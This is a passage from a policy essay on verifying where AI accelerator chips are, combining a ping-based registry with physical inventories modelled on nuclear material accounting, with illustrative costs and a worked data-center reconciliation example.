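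Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, since an accelerator in Singapore could serve a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is true, but physically counting chips does not identify their users either.

### Money and time

By the earlier estimate, one full count of 10 million accelerators would take about 460 inspectors a year to complete. If each inspector costs $150,000 a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the count would cost $69 million, far more than IAPS expects a ping system to cost over several years. That is about $7 per accelerator, or 0.02 percent of the price of an H100 in 2025. Regulators could afford this, but the disruption to data centers might be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

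The delay in detecting theft is harder to justify. A theft goes unnoticed for an average of about 45 days if chips are counted every three months, and six months if they are counted annually. A crate can reach another continent in a day. Counting more often would cost more, but daily pings would cost almost nothing extra.

Even without a complete count, a registry with pings could provide many of the leads needed for export enforcement. Feldgoise describes the aim of that enforcement as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. But a treaty that limits how many accelerators a country may have needs a total that a suspicious rival will accept, and pings cannot supply one if thousands of units are in boxes.

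### Positive inventory control

The nuclear field has a similar debate. *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting* (Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher, 2014) argues that accounting should move from preventing diversion by states to "positive inventory control," in which authorities would continuously know the location and form of all designated material in detail.

| | IAEA safeguards | Positive inventory control |
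|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has a state diverted a significant quantity? | Where is each item, and in what form? |
| Main concern | Diversion by states | Diversion by states and theft by others, including insiders |
| Book inventory | Operators keep it up to date, and states usually report changes monthly | Every facility compiles it daily, and a national system receives it electronically |
| Identifiers | Batch names, which may change | Unique identifiers in one global system |
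| Coverage | Mainly civilian material in states without nuclear weapons | Civilian and military material in all states |

Siegel and colleagues think the IAEA's approach leaves too much unknown. They estimate the uncertainty in global stocks at enough material for many thousands of weapons, and blame institutional inertia and political attitudes more than technology. Their proposal includes "smart" containers that authorities could monitor continuously and query remotely, much like an accelerator that responds to pings.

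The proposal is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a chip registry, yet it also calls for more frequent physical inventories. Siegel and colleagues treat identifiers and remote monitoring as additions to counting, not replacements for it. The comparison is closest for sealed containers, because nuclear plants also handle loose material, which will always need measuring. But the contents of a sealed plutonium container, like those of a boxed accelerator, may not match the label.

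### A registry for the books and zones for the count

The two systems fit together because a material balance has two halves. The registry can supply the book inventory, while the zones supply the physical inventory. In a combined design:

1. The packaging plant opens a record for each accelerator after the final test, with its serial number, model, owner and zone.
2. Staff scan each accelerator or sealed crate that crosses a zone boundary. The registry matches the shipment with the receipt and updates both zones' book inventories the same day.
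3. The record shows whether the accelerator is running, in storage, in transit or broken, so that the regulator knows which units should respond to pings.
4. At the physical inventory, staff scan what they find without seeing the registry's list, and the regulator compares the two.

The table applies this to the data center from the five-zone example, with illustrative figures for the replies.

| Status in the registry | Book inventory | Replied | To check by hand |
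|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 56,030 | 56,000 | 30, plus a sample of the rest |
| Spare | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Failed | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 57,830 | 56,000 | 1,830, plus the sample |

A ping locates an accelerator only to within a few hundred kilometers, which is too imprecise to identify the building, so the operator would also read the serial numbers over the data center's own network. Inspectors would open some servers to check that nobody had faked the readings. If 100 of the 56,000 replies were false, a random sample of about 1,680 units would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Including the 1,830 units that did not reply, inspectors would check about 3,500 accelerators by hand instead of 57,830. They would also have to search the halls and storerooms for unlisted units.

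Suppose the inspectors find 29 of the 30 unexpectedly silent accelerators broken in their slots and the other missing. In the spares store they find an accelerator that is not on the list. The physical inventory is then 57,830 − 1 + 1 = 57,830, and material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. Inspectors who had only the count would see no sign of a problem, and the registry alone would not have shown them the extra unit. By comparing the two, they get two serial numbers to trace.

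Seals and visits also make the pings more trustworthy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chip security should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA verification does, because preventing all tampering is unrealistic. Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone looks for it, which can be done during the inventory.

Where a full zone would be too expensive, the regulator could rely more on the registry. In a catch-all zone, the registry could automatically record each sale between small holders, so the regulator would see within days if a broker was building up a stock by buying from many of them. The broker could still buy under several company names, so the regulator would also have to check who owned the companies and where the accelerators were.
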